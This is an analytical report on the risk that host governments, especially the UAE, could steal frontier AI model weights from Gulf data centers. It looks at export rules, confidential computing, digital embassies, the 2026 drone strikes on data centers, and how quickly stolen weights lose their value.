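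Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended its unveiling in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first 200 megawatts are due this year. OpenAI has since signed more agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). A developer that needs the host's money may find it harder to refuse the host's requests.

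### Rules for chips, but hardly any for weights

Microsoft says the contract it signed with G42 in 2024 holds both companies to US standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security and export controls. Chavez, citing press reports, says the contract provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. Microsoft also reportedly considered a "vault within a vault" to separate the chips and weights from the rest of the site. An arbitrator could make G42 pay for a breach, but payment would not undo the copying of weights.

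US export licenses used to add their own conditions. Microsoft calls the safeguards in its September 2025 licenses "stringent" but does not list them. Two months later, the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and HUMAIN on the condition that the companies met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

G42 has published more detail. Its Regulated Technology Environment screens staff, restricts access and logs activity, and G42 plans to add checks on where the chips are and who uses them. Fortune (2025) reported that the UAE's ambassador to Washington called the arrangement a "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access". G42's terms are mostly about keeping American chips from the wrong users. They could work well against a smuggler or a Chinese front company, but are much weaker against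 the UAE itself, because G42 would have to enforce them against its controlling owner.

In July 2026 the United States dropped most of the license requirements. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE's government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a license. It also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. The rule does not mention model weights.

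Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the security conditions on earlier shipments have lapsed. It predicts that weights will become harder to protect from hackers because the US government can see less and has less legal authority. The approved agencies include the UAE's armed forces, so the host state can now legally buy the same chips and practice opening them for a physical attack. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

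The United States once restricted where some weights could go. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), introduced export controls on certain closed weights, meaning weights their developer has not published, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements, according to Mondaq. None of the published terms for the Gulf projects lists which weights a developer may store there.

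### What the companies have said

Microsoft comes closest to saying whose weights are in the UAE. It wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips there "to provide access to advanced AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic", open-source developers and Microsoft itself. This suggests that the weights are on those chips, but "access" could also mean that a program in the UAE forwards requests to a model elsewhere. Forwarding is plausible for Anthropic's models, because Microsoft said when it added Claude to its Copilot assistant two months earlier that they ran outside Microsoft's own environment. It is less plausible for OpenAI's models, which Microsoft has hosted for years.

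In a 2024 post, *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, OpenAI called for AI chips that can prove their identity and for model weights that only authorized chips can decrypt. It also proposed research on wiping a data center remotely and on systems that react to tampering, both of which a site such as Stargate UAE would need.

Anthropic is more explicit about states. The security standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other thieves. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, a category that would include a host state going after the weights. In a memo that *Wired* published that July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because they would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain. His argument was about training, but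 a cluster that only runs a finished model also holds its weights.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND's security Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for models with other dangerous abilities. Level 4 is one level short of what is needed to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. NVIDIA, whose chips would protect the weights, excludes physical attacks from the protection it promises.

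### Closed models on the customer's own machines

Some developers install a closed model in the customer's building. Google has sold Gemini this way since August 2025, and one version runs without an internet connection. Early customers included Singaporean government agencies. Google and NVIDIA say that confidential computing protects the customer's prompts from outsiders and Gemini's weights from the customer.

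A government customer controls the room, the staff and the law. Disconnecting the server from outside networks also removes the owner's best remaining defense, because a key service abroad can no longer approve each start. Something at the site has to release the key instead, and the owner can't withdraw it later. Only the hardware then protects the weights, and the government can work on that hardware for years without the owner noticing a restart.

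A developer may reasonably accept this when it trusts the customer. In 2025 OpenAI supplied a reasoning model for the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The state holding the servers is OpenAI's own government, which can pressure the company without opening a chip.

### Guidance that leaves out the host

The US standards agency published a draft guide to AI data centers in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which customers want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and the data center operator wants protection from both. The host government is not one of the three parties. The draft names states as attackers in connection with the hardware supply chain and the gateway to outside networks, but not as the government in charge of the site.

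Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing because it isolates data from the data center's operators. They do not mention that its makers exclude physical attacks from the threats it is meant to stop, or that the weights are unencrypted in an AI chip's memory. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the site perimeter, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project. That division makes sense in Virginia, where one team can secure the servers while another hires the guards, but in the Gulf the security of the servers depends on who the guards work for.

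Other guidance has the same gap for different reasons. The SL5 draft assumes loyal staff. The US program for approving foreign data centers in advance includes audits and reporting, but according to Chavez, it had apparently not approved any Gulf company by October 2025.

### Digital embassies

Governments could also try to solve the problem by treaty. A digital embassy, or data embassy, is a data center in one country that operates under another country's law. In 2017, Estonia agreed to set up the first one in Luxembourg, so that its government could keep working if Russia attacked. Monaco followed in 2021. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Saudi Arabia had drafted a law for such sites but not enacted it.

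G42 (2026) now sells digital embassies. Two governments first agree whose law applies to the data and systems. Core42 then enforces that law through Greenshield, a set of controls covering identity, access, security and audits. According to Bloomberg Law, such a treaty would aim for the greatest possible immunity from local courts. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes common terms proposed by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, including access rights, encryption and how a guest can leave.

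These schemes are mainly for governments' own data. According to Reed Smith, the strictest type of site in the Saudi draft would host only data belonging to a foreign state that has a treaty with Saudi Arabia. An AI developer would need its home government to negotiate a treaty on its behalf. That treaty could block quiet legal routes, such as a court order to a local technician, and turn any seizure into a dispute between two states.

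A treaty still can't stop a government that decides to break it. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, calls this arrangement "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". Ordinary embassies have had stronger legal protection for much longer, yet in November 1979 a crowd took over the US embassy in Tehran and seized hostages, and Iran's government then backed the occupation. The embassy staff had shredded many secret papers, but the Iranians pieced them back together and published them. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran in May 1980, but Iran kept the hostages until January 1981.

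Another problem with Greenshield is that Core42 would enforce the guest's rights, so a guest worried about the UAE would be relying on a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls.

### The 2026 attacks

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. They "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, according to an Amazon statement reported by Fortune (2026). Firefighters shut off one site's power and its generators, and Amazon told customers it was waiting for permission to restore power, according to 404 Media. The local authorities had good reason to step in, and within hours they had taken control of an American company's servers.

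At the end of April, Amazon expected the recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The service was still disrupted in September. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

The reports do not mention stolen disks or weights, but damage to a site would make theft by a host state much easier to hide. Hundreds of servers restart at once, cameras are down, and strangers have good reasons to carry equipment in and out. A restart that would normally make the owner suspicious would not stand out. After such an attack, the owner should refuse keys to every server at the site until someone it trusts has inspected it.

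The Straits Times reports that the UAE now plans to spread the campus over several locations, add air defenses and put some facilities underground. Those changes should help defend against Iran, but they don't protect the model weights from the UAE itself, and each new site needs its own trusted inspectors.

### How long does protection have to last?

Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a thief who stole today's leading model would be about 14 points behind in a year, or 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

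A state can also download open models for free, so stealing a closed model is useful only while it is better than the open ones. Epoch estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using the new index, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both estimates predate the current models, so the table uses them as a range.

| Time since the stolen model's release | Compared with the newest leading model | Compared with the best open model, if open models lag by 3 months | If they lag by 12 months |
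|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level | 3.5 points ahead | 14 points ahead |
| 3 months | 3.5 points behind | Level | 10.5 points ahead |
| 6 months | 7 points behind | 3.5 points behind | 7 points ahead |
| 12 months | 14 points behind | 10.5 points behind | Level |
| 24 months | 28 points behind | 24.5 points behind | 14 points behind |

A leading model thus stays ahead of free ones for three months to a year after its release. The index is an average, so a model may stay ahead for longer at a particular task. A state could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research, and keep that gain after the model is out of date. An owner who wants to allow for these cases should aim to keep the weights safe for a year or two.

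That target covers only one theft of one model, since a state with a repeatable attack would get each new model too.

### Abilities that do not go out of date

Some dangerous abilities lose their value more slowly. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that help doesn't become less dangerous when better models come out, because human bodies aren't patched against new threats the way software is.

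A stolen model would gradually become less useful for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would find. But many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates, and the stolen model would keep working against those.

A capable host state already has biologists and hackers, so the larger danger may be that the weights spread beyond it. A corrupt official could sell them, or another state could steal them from the host. If an open model with the same ability came out a year later, the theft would bring the danger forward by a year. But if developers of open models deliberately left that ability out, the stolen weights could remain the easiest source of it for much longer. A general index can't show which of these will happen.

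### Sending older or smaller models

The owner could keep its best weights at home and send only older models abroad, but a model old enough to be worthless to thieves would also be worth little to customers. Suppose the owner sends a model abroad six months after release. If open models lag by three months, that model is already slightly worse than a free one, so a thief gains almost nothing and customers have little reason to pay for it. If they lag by a year, the model is still 7 points ahead, which makes it worth buying and also worth stealing.

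Smaller models are a better compromise for many jobs. For example, a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 came close to the original in mathematics, and at 8 bits per weight it would fit on a single AI chip. A small model can still be dangerous, because a new one can be more capable than a larger, older one. The owner should therefore base the decision on tests of what a model can do rather than on its size or release date.

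Customers abroad could still use the strongest models over the network. Abu Dhabi is roughly 11,000 kilometers from Virginia, so a round trip through optical fiber takes at least 110 milliseconds, and perhaps 200 in practice. G42 advertises latency of less than 60 milliseconds to about half the world's population. The difference hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds to generate.

Speed is therefore a weak reason to put the best weights in the Gulf. The stronger reasons are cheap energy, investment and customers who don't want their prompts to leave the country. A government can reasonably want the computing done at home to protect its prompts from American courts and spies, while the developer can reasonably want it done in the United States to keep its weights from that government. They could divide the work by running a smaller model locally for confidential documents and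 the strongest model in the United States for questions the customer is willing to send there.

For models that do go abroad, the owner can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In 2025 a team led by Kyle O'Brien removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A state with its own biologists could supply it, so filtering would limit harm more if the weights later reached people without such expertise.
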